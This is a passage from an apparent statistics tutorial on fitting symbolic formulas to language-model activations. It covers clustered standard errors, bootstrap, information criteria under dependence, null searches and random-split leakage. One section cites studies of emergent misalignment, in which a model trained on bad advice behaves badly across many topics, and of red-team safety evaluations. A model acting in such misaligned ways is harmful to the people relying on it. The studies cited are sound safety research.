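This improves on counting blocks, but dependence still enters through V. To define V, Ziemann and colleagues multiply the best candidate's residual at each row by a rescaled difference between another candidate and the best one. They sum these products over the rows, divide by √n, and take the largest variance that any nearby candidate gives. That variance includes the covariances between products at different rows. For one linear input and equal groups, V equals the residual variance times Moulton's factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ_x ρ_e, so V/n is the residual variance divided by the effective sample size. The theorem therefore supports an effective size of 1,826 for the slope in the running example, well above the 100 from counting documents but well below the 20,000 rows.

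V reduces to the plain residual variance when the residuals average zero at each row regardless of what came before. Ziemann and colleagues work out this case for linear regression. Independent measurement errors in a sensor would meet this condition. The residuals of a deterministic network usually don't, because they contain omitted variables that persist from token to token. When the input also persists, the covariances remain in V.

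Formula search can break other conditions too. The set of short formulas isn't convex, because the average of x² and cos x is longer than either and may exceed the size limit. It is realizable only if some short formula exactly matches the target's average given the inputs. Ziemann and colleagues note that a modified fitting procedure can remove this condition, but an ordinary search only minimizes error. Lubana and colleagues found that activations are also not stationary along a document.

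Even with fresh noise, the running example's 100 documents may be too few to meet the burn-in. In the linear case, the number of blocks has to be at least some constant times k × [d + ln(1/δ)]. With blocks of k = 200 tokens, d = 3 fitted constants and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, that is about 1,200 documents times the constant, which the theorem doesn't specify.

### Repairing the interval

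Computing a design effect requires estimates of ρ_x and ρ_e and assumes a simple pattern of correlation. Group-robust standard errors, which economists call cluster-robust, avoid both. For a single slope, the researcher fits the formula as usual, adds up x_i e_i within each document, squares each document's total, and adds the squares:

estimated variance = Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} x_i e_i)² / (Σ x_i²)².

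A document's total is small if its errors cancel and large if they reinforce each other, whatever the pattern of correlation. For an exponent b, the researcher replaces x with a·xᵇ·ln x, adjusted for the other constants.

The method assumes that different groups are independent, and it needs many of them. Cameron and Miller point out that least squares makes the sum of x_i e_i over the whole table exactly zero. Putting every row in one group would therefore give an estimated variance of zero. Cameron and Miller say there is no clear cut-off for too few groups, and that depending on the case it may mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, even when the groups are equal in size.

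With few groups, the standard errors tend to be too small. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend against relying on the basic version alone. One common adjustment takes the interval's multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.26 instead of 1.96 for ten documents. Another is the jackknife, which leaves out one group at a time, refits the constants, and measures how much they move:

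estimated variance = [(G − 1)/G] × Σ_g (β̂ without group g − β̂)².

MacKinnon and colleagues report that in simulations this version usually gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. For a formula with a handful of constants, 100 refits take little compute, and comparing them also shows whether the result depends on a single document. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that intervals can be unreliable when a few groups are much larger than the rest, so an interval from a table dominated by three long books may be unreliable even if the table has 100 documents.

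Subtracting each document's mean from the target and inputs is a simpler repair that works if the omitted variable shifts every token in a document by the same amount. MacKinnon and colleagues show that some dependence remains when the shift varies within a group. For example, if the target is higher in code documents at variable names but not at brackets, the residuals at variable names remain correlated after the subtraction. An input that distinguishes names from brackets would then pick up the remaining dependence.

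Choosing the groups matters as much as choosing the method. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which groups that were too narrow produced false findings far too often, and the problem grew as the number of rows increased but the number of groups did not. Groups that were too broad also caused some false findings and made intervals unnecessarily wide. One cautious rule is to try each plausible grouping and keep the largest standard error. If prompts combine a set of templates with a set of names, rows can be related through a shared template or a shared name. The researcher can then add the variances computed by template and by name, and subtract the variance computed by template–name pair, which would otherwise be counted twice.

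A placebo test is a rough check on the chosen grouping. The researcher gives each document a random number, adds that number to the regression as an input, tests whether it is significant, and repeats this many times. A valid 5% test should find an effect about 5% of the time. In the running example, a test with naive standard errors would find one about 67% of the time.

The bootstrap is a more flexible correction because it works for any quantity the researcher can recompute. To get an interval for an exponent, the researcher draws 100 documents at random with replacement, keeps all the rows of each, and refits the constants. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted exponents forms the interval. Drawing individual rows instead would break up the documents and reproduce the naive interval. For one long text with no natural groups, the researcher can resample contiguous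 blocks, as long as the blocks are much longer than the distance over which the correlation fades.

Researchers who evaluate language models already do this. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) resamples whole documents and uses the same draw for both conditions when comparing two. Sharing the draw is also sensible when comparing two formulas, since it removes variation that affects them equally. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hierarchical version that resamples people and then the texts within each person, which gives more conservative intervals than resampling people alone.

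The size of the correction depends heavily on group size. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups instead of pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking of the models unchanged in all 10,000 draws. These wider intervals correspond to a within-group correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12, about the same as in the running example. With 200 rows per group instead of six, a correlation of 0.1 makes the interval for a mean 4.6 times as wide as it would be if the rows were independent.

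Bootstraps can fail when there are few groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 84 model responses for each of 20 test items. A standard large-sample test of one effect gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled the items gave 0.18. The estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples contained so few harmful responses that their standard errors became unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result, but large-sample tests often find false effects when there are few groups, so that value is somewhat suspect too. Adding test items might resolve the disagreement, which collecting more responses to the same 20 items would not do.

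### The unit of inference in current practice

Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly on many topics after training on bad advice about one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied the activations behind it in one 14-billion-parameter model. In an appendix on the "unit of inference", Nadaf counts each distinct prompt, along with its paraphrases and all the responses to it, as one observation.

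| Set of responses | Judged responses | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements at the first training step | 5,200 | 8 |
| Interventions on the activations | 2,100 | 83 |
| Training on different numbers of topics | 670 | 52 |

Nadaf points out that counting responses as independent narrows the estimate's interval without changing the estimate, so the mistake is hard to spot. The appendix gives the shrinkage of the standard error as roughly the square root of the number of responses per prompt, which is the worst case, where all responses to a prompt are perfectly correlated. With 650 responses per prompt, that is a factor of 25, while a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 would give a factor of 8.

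Nadaf initially concluded that an effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations because its 95% interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139. The calculation assumed that the 195 rows, drawn from 75 prompts, were independent. If rows from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the interval would widen to about −0.48 to 0.28 and extend beyond the 0.4 limit. Nadaf therefore concludes only that the test did not detect an effect.

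Nadaf also notes that resampling prompts shows how a result might change with other prompts, but not with another training run. Similarly, resampling documents can give a sound interval for an exponent in a formula fitted to one network's activations, but it can't show whether a second training run would produce the same exponent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the design effect to safety tests, in which evaluators write many prompts from a few templates and count harmful responses. With a correlation of 0.1, families of 10 related prompts give a design effect of 1.9, and families of 25 give 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts were flagged after five responses were sampled for each. Those figures give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts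 that cause trouble. The share of harmful responses can't be calculated from them because the report doesn't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

Kaur proposes that evaluators report the number of rows, the unit of analysis, the rows per group, the correlation and the effective sample size. Kaur reviewed nine reports on leading AI models, and none described the dependence among its samples. Kaur also warns that the design effect corrects a variance, and that using the effective sample size as the row count in a likelihood is only a rough approximation.

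## Why searching many formulas makes the error larger

The corrections so far apply to a single formula whose form the researcher fixed before looking at the data. A formula search compares a huge number of candidates and reports those that fit best, so some of the reported fit will be luck. Dependence between rows makes the chance part of each candidate's fit vary more, and the search picks out the most extreme cases.

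### The best fit among unrelated formulas

If a formula's output is unrelated to the target, the correlation between the two in N independent rows still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. If the researcher fits a slope and an offset to the output, R² equals the square of this correlation, so N × R² behaves like z², where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average of z² is 1, so with 20,000 rows the average R² is 0.00005.

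Now suppose the search tries M such formulas, and treat them as independent of one another. For large t, the chance that z lies more than t from zero is roughly e^(−t²/2). About one of the M formulas gets that far when M × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which means t² = 2 ln M. The best R² that luck alone would produce is therefore about

2 ln M / N.

When the rows are dependent, the effective sample size replaces N. The table uses the running example, where the effective sample size for the mean was 957.

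| Unrelated formulas tried | Best R² by luck, 20,000 independent rows | Best R² by luck, effective sample size 957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.043 |

These values are slightly too high. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the large-sample distribution of the best fit that arises by chance. For a million candidates, their result gives a median N × R² of 24.6, compared with 27.6 from the simple formula. This lowers the bottom-line figure for a million formulas from 0.029 to 0.026. Correcting for the small number of documents, only 100, lowers it further to about 0.023.

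Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with gene data from 90 people. They used a standard method to select 25 predictors of one gene's activity from 47,292 candidates, and the resulting fit had a correlation of 0.92 with the recorded values. Even if the candidates were unrelated to the target and to each other, the best single one would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the target by chance, and combining 25 of them would raise the correlation much further.

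The figure of 957 applies only to formulas whose output is constant within each document. As with a fitted slope, the design effect for a correlation depends on the product of the within-group correlations of the formula's output and the target. A formula whose output varies freely from token to token fits by chance no better than it would with independent rows. But because the search selects the best fit, formulas with persistent output dominate the results even if they are rare. If only 1,000 of a million formulas unrelated to the target were constant within documents, the best fit among them would have an R² of about 0.014, ten times that of the best fit among the other 999,000.

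In a real search, the candidate formulas are not independent of each other. Many differ by one node, and many look different but are algebraically the same. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generated every formula in one variable up to complexity 10 from a set of eight symbols. They found 5.2 million valid expression trees but only 134,234 distinct functions. Many of those functions have similar shapes over any limited range.

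This overlap reduces the effective value of M, but M enters only through its logarithm. Removing 97% of the 5.2 million trees lowers 2 ln M from 30.9 to 23.6. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 unrelated inputs and found that giving 500 of them a correlation of 0.8 with each other changed the distribution of the best chance fit only a little.

Combining inputs makes the error larger. If a search can choose any five of 1,000 unrelated inputs and give each its own coefficient, N × R² is roughly the sum of the five largest values of z², or about 47. With an effective sample size of 957, R² is about 0.05.

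### What dependence does to a complexity penalty

Complexity penalties are supposed to keep such terms out. The BIC, N ln(loss) + p ln N, adds ln N for each fitted constant, which is 9.9 for 20,000 rows. Suppose a researcher tests one useless input that has the same value for every row in a document, such as the random number in a placebo test. If the rows were independent, adding this input would lower N ln(loss) by an amount distributed approximately as the square of a standard normal variable. The drop would exceed the 9.9 penalty about once in 600 tries.

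With a residual correlation of 0.1, the design effect for this input is 20.9, and the fall in N ln(loss) behaves like 20.9 × z² instead. The penalty is still 9.9, so the BIC now favours the input whenever z² exceeds 0.47, as it would with a penalty of only 0.47 on independent rows. This happens 49% of the time.

Using the effective sample size only in the penalty makes the problem worse. The penalty falls from ln 20,000 = 9.9 to ln 957 = 6.9 while the apparent gain stays inflated, so the search accepts the useless input 57% of the time.

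Bartlett and colleagues use a different score, the description length, which is the amount of information needed to transmit the data with the help of the formula. The sender first transmits the formula and then the errors that the formula leaves. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. For a formula with k nodes, s distinct symbols and p fitted constants θ, the description length is

−ln(likelihood) + k ln s + Σ ln c − (p/2) ln 3 + Σ (½ ln I + ln|θ|),

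where the c's are whole numbers produced by algebraic simplification, and I measures how sharply the likelihood falls when a constant moves away from its best value. Lower is better. The second term makes longer formulas more expensive even if they have no extra constants, which the BIC does not do. The final sum is the cost of transmitting each constant to a sensible precision.

For a single constant, 1/√I is roughly its naive standard error, so the constant contributes ln t to the final sum, where t is its distance from zero in naive standard errors. Suppose the search adds cw to ax + b, where w is the useless input. If all fitted constants count as one symbol, k rises from 5 to 9 and s from 4 to 5, so k ln s rises by 7.6 nats. The new constant adds ln t − 0.5, and the better fit reduces the description length by t²/2. The longer formula therefore has the shorter description length when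 t exceeds about 4.1.

That would happen about once in 24,000 tries if the rows were independent, but it happens 37% of the time with a design effect of 20.9. The average saving from the useless input rises from 0.5 nats to 10.5, while the penalty for its constant rises by only 1.5 nats. An error of this size matters because Desmond treats a difference of 7.12 nats between two formulas for the expansion of the universe as a probability ratio of 1,240 to 1.

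The description length also omits the information needed to identify which symbols the formula uses. Bartlett and colleagues note that the recipient would have to know this in advance. The omission is small in their searches, which have only one input variable. But naming one of 1,000 activations takes ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, and a researcher could reasonably add this amount for every input in the formula.

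The description length accounts for dependence between samples if the likelihood does. Bartlett and colleagues treated 32 measurements of the expansion rate as independent for simplicity, but for 1,590 supernovae they used a likelihood that included the correlations between all pairs of measurements, which astronomers had published with the data. For activations, the researcher would have to estimate the correlations from the residuals, which differ from one formula to the next.

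### Criteria that allow for dependence

Surveys often sample many people from the same few places, and statisticians have developed several corrections for this. The simplest starts from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates how well a formula would predict new data and adds a penalty of 2 for each fitted constant. When the rows are independent, this penalty offsets, on average, the noise that each constant fits in the training rows.

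When rows are dependent, a constant absorbs more noise. Lumley and Scott (2015), in *AIC and BIC for Modeling with Complex Survey Data*, therefore multiply the penalty by the average design effect of the fitted constants:

−2 ln(likelihood) + 2p × (average design effect).

If the rows are independent and equally weighted, this criterion becomes the one Takeuchi published in 1976 for models that may be wrong. If the model is also correct, it becomes the ordinary AIC. Lumley and Scott show that in large samples, choosing a formula by this criterion is equivalent to cross-validation that leaves out one sampling unit at a time, which here would be one document.

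To account for correlated samples, one version of the BIC corrects both the gain in fit and the penalty for extra constants. For one extra constant, the researcher divides the estimate by its group-robust standard error, squares the result, and keeps the constant if the square exceeds the logarithm of the effective sample size. Duplicating every row doesn't change the criterion. But the criterion applies only when all the candidates are special cases of one larger formula. Many formulas on a Pareto front, such as x² and cos x, don't meet this condition unless the researcher fits a larger formula that contains both.

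A different approach is to use a multilevel model, which gives each document its own random offset, so the likelihood already allows for correlation within documents. Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022), in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion*, derive the BIC penalty for such models. With documents as the groups, the penalty is the logarithm of the number of documents for an input that is constant within each document, and the logarithm of the number of rows for an input that varies within documents and has the same slope in all of them.

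Common software doesn't follow this rule. Cho and colleagues found that SPSS, R and Mplus use the number of rows for every constant, while a standard SAS procedure uses the number of groups, so two programs can rank the same models differently.

The table compares these criteria on the useless input. The AIC and BIC rows marked "uncorrected" are calculated as if the activation samples were independent, which they are not.

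| Criterion | Apparent gain | Penalty | Chance of keeping the useless input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, if rows really were independent | z² | 9.9 | 0.17% |
| AIC, uncorrected | 20.9 z² | 2 | 76% |
| BIC, uncorrected | 20.9 z² | 9.9 | 49% |
| BIC, effective sample size in the penalty only | 20.9 z² | 6.9 | 57% |
| BIC, number of documents in the penalty only | 20.9 z² | 4.6 | 64% |
| AIC, Lumley and Scott | 20.9 z² | 41.8 | 16% |
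| BIC, Lumley and Scott | z² | 6.9 | 0.9% |
| BIC, Cho and colleagues | z² | 4.6 | 3.2% |

The corrected AIC keeps the input 16% of the time, the same as the ordinary AIC with independent rows. The two corrected BICs differ because one uses the effective sample size, close to 1,000, and the other uses the number of documents, 100. Their penalties differ by 2.3. This gap doesn't grow as documents are added, and the theory behind the BIC leaves out constants of this kind. With only 100 documents, though, the BIC with the smaller penalty makes more than three times as many false inclusions as the other.

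All of these rates are for one input. If a search separately tests 1,000 useless inputs that are constant within documents, Lumley and Scott's BIC will accept about nine of them. The search therefore still needs a correction for its size, even after correcting for dependence.

### How the criteria perform in formula search

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested the standard criteria on seven known formulas. For each formula, they generated 100 training points and added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to 10% of the signal's. They then replaced random parts of the true formula with random expressions and refitted the constants, until they had 100 altered formulas with lower training error than the true formula. They used each criterion to rank the true formula alongside the altered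 ones and recorded its position.

| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula | Range over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 | 2–8 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2–11 |
| AIC with small-sample correction | 7.4 | 4–12 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4–15 |
| Bootstrap estimate of error | 31.7 | 7–74 |
| Training error alone | 61.7 | 21–91 |

The description length also gave the lowest or nearly the lowest test error among its top choices in six of the seven datasets. Soltani and colleagues recommend it as the default, with the BIC as second choice.

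This ranking may not hold for activations. The noise in the comparison was independent, and every likelihood-based criterion used the true noise level, which a researcher working with activations doesn't know. The BIC did better than the AIC because its penalty per constant was 4.6 instead of 2. In the running example, dependence reduces the BIC's penalty to the equivalent of 0.47, about a quarter of the AIC's usual penalty.

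Soltani and colleagues warn that the criteria can fail when the errors are not independent, and cite a study of 20 real datasets in which no criterion was reliable. They suggest that the studies' results may differ because of unsuitable likelihood assumptions and the way each study produced its candidate formulas.

Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026), in *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*, point out that the usual justifications for the BIC and the description length assume that one candidate formula is true. But most formulas in a search are imperfect approximations, and it may be impossible to write the true relationship with the available symbols. Billa et al. add that counting constants can misstate a formula's flexibility, since some constants are redundant or barely affect the output. The AIC aims at prediction, so it depends less on having a true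 candidate, but its penalty still relies on counting constants.

A short formula for an activation is almost always an approximation, so many extra terms will bring small but real improvements. As with the 1% gain considered earlier, adding such terms will improve the BIC once there are enough rows, so the formula will grow as the researcher records more data. Dependence between rows makes this harder to detect, because terms that fit by chance and terms that are slightly useful produce similar gains.

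Billa and colleagues propose fitting each formula's constants separately in five equal subsets of the training data, each with a different mixture of input values, and scoring the formula using the average of the five sets of constants. Wrong formulas often need different constants for different inputs, so averaging makes them fit worse. Averaging barely affects the fit of a correct formula in a large sample, because the same constants work for all inputs.

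In tests on synthetic data and ten real datasets, this improved the balance between accuracy and complexity, whether the search ranked formulas by likelihood alone, AIC or BIC. It also recovered the true formulas more often in the synthetic tests.

These tests also assumed independent errors. If rows from one document are in several subsets, those subsets share the document's offset, and the separate fits may agree on the same accidental constant. Keeping each document in one subset would make agreement between the fits more informative. However, the method's guarantee for correct formulas requires the target to depend on the inputs in the same way in every subset, and document offsets can break this condition when there are few documents.

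### False fits from shared drift

Two unrelated quantities can look related because both change slowly. Whelan, in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, notes that statisticians knew of this problem by 1926, when Udny Yule published a paper on "nonsense-correlations" between time series. Granger and Newbold made it widely known in economics with *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), where they objected that researchers kept publishing regressions with a high R² and strongly autocorrelated errors.

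Granger and Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus fresh noise. A standard test at the 5% level still found a relationship 76% of the time. According to teaching notes from Reed College, the error rate returns to normal if the researcher analyses the changes from one step to the next, because those changes are independent. Without this correction, the apparent significance keeps growing as the series get longer, because R² does not shrink towards zero.

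Activations differ from random walks because the network limits their size, but Lubana and colleagues found that their distribution changes with token position, which can produce a similar error. Suppose two activations are unrelated apart from a shared upward trend along each document, and the trend explains 5% of the variance of each. Their correlation is then 0.05, so each explains 0.25% of the variance in the other. That is nearly twice the best R² that a million unrelated formulas would reach by chance in 20,000 independent rows. A formula predicting one activation from the other would easily pass the BIC, with a gain of 50 against a penalty of 9.9.

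Unlike a lucky fit, this kind will hold up on unseen documents if every document has the same trend, because one activation does predict the other. That doesn't show that the network computes one activation from the other, and the prediction may fail on texts of a different length.

The researcher can check for shared drift by adding token position to the list of inputs, or by subtracting each activation's average at that position across all documents, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did before measuring autocorrelation. Subtracting the average does not remove drift in the spread of the values. Analysing changes from one token to the next, as economists do with time series, would remove document offsets and most slow trends, but it would also remove any real relationship between slowly changing features. It complicates the search too, because the change in x² depends on x as well as on the change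 in x.

Drift can also appear during training. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied retrieval heads, parts of a language model's attention blocks that copy information from earlier in the text. Across 45 versions of one model saved during training, the number of retrieval heads had a correlation of −0.75 with the average size of certain attention weights. Bayram reports this only as an association and does not ask which change came first, because both series are strongly autocorrelated. If both had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, for example, the 45 versions would give about as much information about the correlation as five independent ones.

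### The null search

To measure how much fit the search finds by luck, a researcher can break the connection between inputs and target, rerun the entire search, and record the best score. Unlike a calculation, this measurement doesn't require an estimate of M, because the rerun covers the same kinds of formulas with the same overlaps between them.

Shuffling the targets row by row would be a mistake. It would destroy the within-document correlation and produce scores close to those for 20,000 independent rows, around 0.001 for a million candidates. A real search on dependent rows could easily beat that with a useless formula. The shuffle has to keep the dependence intact:

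1. Cut all documents to the same length and run the real search, recording the best R² at each complexity.
2. Give each document the complete target sequence of another document chosen at random, keeping the tokens in order and leaving the inputs where they are.
3. Run the search again with the same operators, size limit and computing budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compare the real scores with the shuffled ones at each complexity.

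After the swap, the target has the same document offsets, autocorrelation and average trend along the text as before. Any remaining fit comes from luck or shared drift. If b of B null searches score at least as well as the real one at a complexity chosen in advance, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Nineteen null searches can give a p-value as low as 0.05, and the full test then takes 20 times as much computation as the original search.

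In the running example, suppose the real search finds a formula with an R² of 0.02. The formula lowers N ln(loss) by about 404, far more than the BIC's penalty for a few constants. But if the null searches typically reach an R² of 0.023, the formula fits no better than one found by chance.

This test checks whether the search found anything, so a formula can pass because of one good term and still contain several useless ones. To test an added term, the researcher can keep the shorter formula, swap its residuals between documents, and search for the best term to add. The improvement in the real data should exceed the improvements found after swapping.

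The researcher also has to decide which documents can swap target values. If code and prose have different target values, swapping between them breaks the link between the target and the type of document, so a formula that only distinguishes code from prose will pass the test. Swapping only within each type is a stricter test. With few groups, there may be too few possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. Four prompt templates can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.04.

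For formulas that are weighted sums of inputs, Fan and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less computation. Their method in effect fits weighted sums of the real inputs to random noise many times, which keeps the correlations between the inputs. It assumes independent rows, but a researcher could adapt it to documents by generating noise with the same within-document correlation as the target. This noise would also work as the artificial target in a full null search when documents have very different lengths.

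Bayram's study contains a small example of a permutation test that accounts for groups. The study tested whether attention weights differed in size between retrieval heads and other attention heads in four language models. Heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they are not independent. Bayram therefore shuffled the "retrieval" labels only among heads in the same layer, recalculated the difference in average weight size, and repeated this 10,000 times.

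In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, an ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.000007, while the layer-by-layer test gave 0.43. The differences in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B remained significant, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.0001, but were in opposite directions.

Unlike swapping whole documents, shuffling within layers preserves differences between layers. If retrieval heads are concentrated in layers with large weights, every shuffle keeps that pattern. The LLaMA-2 result therefore shows that the layers can account for the difference, which may be a real effect of depth rather than just chance.

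In the fourth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the p-value was 0.9998, so almost every shuffle produced a difference at least as large as the real one. That would be very unlikely if the shuffled differences were centred on zero. The layers alone probably produce a sizeable difference in that model, and heads within the same layer may differ in the opposite direction. Bayram's separate measure of association within layers was indeed negative, at −0.15. Plotting the shuffled scores before calculating a p-value would reveal such an offset. In a formula search, shuffling targets within documents would also preserve any link between document averages, so a formula that predicts only those averages would score about as well after the shuffle as before.

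## How a random split lets a false formula pass

A held-out test takes much less computation than repeated null searches, but a random split puts tokens from almost every document in both the training and test sets. A formula that has fitted chance patterns in the training documents then scores well on the test set, because the same patterns recur there.

### Offsets stored in a formula

Write the target as

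y = f(x) + b + e,

where f(x) is the law the researcher hopes to find, b is an offset that all tokens in a document share, and e is noise that varies independently from token to token. A formula can't derive b from the law, but it can still fit it if the inputs carry traces of document identity. Activations in deep layers do carry such traces, since they have document-wide offsets of their own. Some combination of them may take a different value in each document, and a formula built on that combination can output a different number for each document.

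In the running example of 100 documents with 200 tokens each, suppose there is no law. The target has a variance of 1, of which the offset contributes 0.1 and the noise 0.9. An 80/20 random split leaves about 160 training rows and 40 test rows in each document. Suppose also that a formula is flexible enough to output the average target value of each document's training rows. That average equals the document's offset plus the mean of 160 noise values, and this mean has a variance of 0.9/160, or 0.0056.

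On a test row from the same document, the offset cancels. The mean squared error is 0.9 + 0.0056 = 0.906, and the test R² is 0.094, even though the formula does not describe a real law.

On an unseen document, this formula can at best output the stored offset of some training document, which is unrelated to the new one. The stored offset has a variance of 0.1056, all of which adds to the error. This raises the mean squared error to 1.106 and lowers R² to −0.106, so the formula does worse than predicting the mean.

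Recording more tokens from these documents raises the false score slightly. With 2,000 tokens per document, the stored averages are more precise and the test R² rises to 0.099. The score cannot exceed ρ, the share of the target's variance that comes from differences between documents. Exact copies, such as the identical openings of prompts built from one template, have a ρ of 1, so a formula that fits the training copies perfectly also gets a perfect score on the test copies.

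For short formulas, document offsets are a more realistic danger than correlation between neighbouring tokens, although that correlation could in principle leak much more. In the earlier example, where the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ, 64% of test tokens away from the ends of a document have both neighbours in the training data under an 80/20 random split, and those neighbours' target values explain about 46% of the variance at the token between them. But a formula doesn't have access to those values. To exploit them, it would have to encode thousands of separate stretches of text in its constants, which a short formula can't do. Storing part of the pattern of 100 document offsets takes far fewer constants.

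### Why longer formulas look better validated

Few formulas on a Pareto front could store all 100 offsets, but each added term can store some of them. Suppose a formula contains p useless terms, each with its own constant, and each term takes one value per document that is unrelated to the target. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the 100 offsets can vary in 99 independent ways, so the p terms capture on average p/99 of their variance. The table follows from this, assuming the terms' values are normally distributed.

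| Useless constants | Training R² | Test R², random split | R² on unseen documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
| 25 | 0.027 | 0.024 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 0.053 | 0.048 | −0.11 |
| One offset per document | 0.106 | 0.094 | −0.11 |

(The last row describes the formula from the worked example, which gives a new document the stored offset of a training document. A weighted sum with nearly 99 useless terms would do far worse on unseen documents, because its weights would be very unstable.)

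Each added useless term raises the test score but lowers the real performance. The usual sign of overfitting, a test R² well below the training R², hardly appears. With 50 useless constants, the training R² is 0.053 and the test R² is 0.048, a gap that most researchers would regard as normal.

A significance test on the held-out rows doesn't help either. With ten useless constants, the gain of 0.010 on 4,000 test rows is about three naive standard errors. The gain is real for these 100 documents, so testing more of their tokens would only confirm it.

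The table's figures of 10 and 25 constants assume arbitrary terms, but a search picks the best ones, so it needs fewer to reach the same chance fit. In the earlier calculation, choosing the best five of 1,000 unrelated document-level inputs gave a chance R² of about 0.05, as much as 50 arbitrary terms would give. A random split would preserve about nine-tenths of that R² on the test rows, because nearly all of the variance in the documents' training averages comes from the offsets. On unseen documents, the same five terms would lower R² by about 0.05.

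The effect also distorts the choice of formula when a true law exists. Suppose the law explains 30% of the target's variance, document offsets explain 10% and the remaining 60% is noise. The true formula scores 0.30 on any fair test. A longer formula that combines the law with stored offsets scores up to 0.396 on a random split, but only about 0.196 on unseen documents. A researcher who chooses by test score will keep the longer formula and describe it as validated on held-out data. Even if the chosen formula contains the correct law, its extra terms will look like further discoveries about the network.

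### The bias as a covariance

The gap between the random-split score and real performance has a general form. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, analysed cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test so that every row serves as a test row once. For squared error, they showed that the true error on new data exceeds the cross-validated error by

2 × (C_test − C_new),

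where C_test is the average covariance between a held-out row's target and its prediction, given the inputs, and C_new is the same covariance for the new rows the researcher really wants to predict. If the new rows come from unseen documents, C_new is zero. In the worked example, prediction and target share only the offset, so C_test is 0.1 and the bias is 0.2, which is exactly the difference between 0.906 and 1.106.

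By this result, a random split is correct if the researcher only wants to predict more tokens from the same 100 documents, because C_new then equals C_test and the R² of 0.094 is an unbiased estimate. Rabinowicz and Rosset object to the common belief that correlated rows always invalidate ordinary cross-validation. They argue that its validity depends on whether the test rows are related to the training rows in the same way as future rows will be. But a researcher who offers a formula as a description of a network's computation is making a claim about text in general, which random splits don't test.

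In an intermediate case, half of the offset variance comes from differences between websites, and the formula is used on new documents from the same websites. If each new document gets the stored offset of a training document from its own website, C_new is 0.05 and the bias is 0.1. The true R² is then about −0.006, so the false score disappears but the formula barely worsens predictions.

Changing the fitting method doesn't remove the bias. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of generalised least squares, a regression method that accounts for correlations but doesn't predict group offsets. Its cross-validated error is still too low, because the offsets in the training data affect its fitted coefficients. Fitting the constants in a short formula causes the same bias, though the effect is small when there are only one or two constants.

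For methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training targets, Rabinowicz and Rosset estimate the bias directly from the weights and the correlations and add it to the error. A formula search's predictions aren't weighted sums of this kind. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the approach to any model and to several other measures of error. They estimate the size of the offsets and the noise, simulate many sets of targets, refit the model to each set, and measure the covariance between the held-out predictions and the simulated targets. For a formula search, each refit means running the whole search again.

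Both analyses also assume that the inputs vary independently from row to row and that only the targets share an offset. Activations don't meet this assumption, so the correction can be too small. With 50 useless constants in the table above, twice the covariance is 0.10, but the gap between the last two columns is 0.16. The remainder arises because the fitted weights' predictions vary more on new documents than on the ones used for fitting.

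Regression trees are closer to formula search, because their form also depends on the data. A tree divides the rows at thresholds such as x₁ < 0 and makes one prediction for each part. *Trees-Based Models for Correlated Data* (2021) argues that if the loss ignores correlation, the fitting procedure tends to choose thresholds that separate the training data's clusters, which doesn't help predict uncorrelated rows.

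One of its examples has four rows in two clusters, where each target has variance 2 and rows in the same cluster have covariance 1. If a model predicts each row from the other row in its cluster, the expected cross-validated squared error is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, the same as for always predicting the true mean. For uncorrelated rows the error is 4, so the correction adds 2.

### Predicting brain recordings from activations

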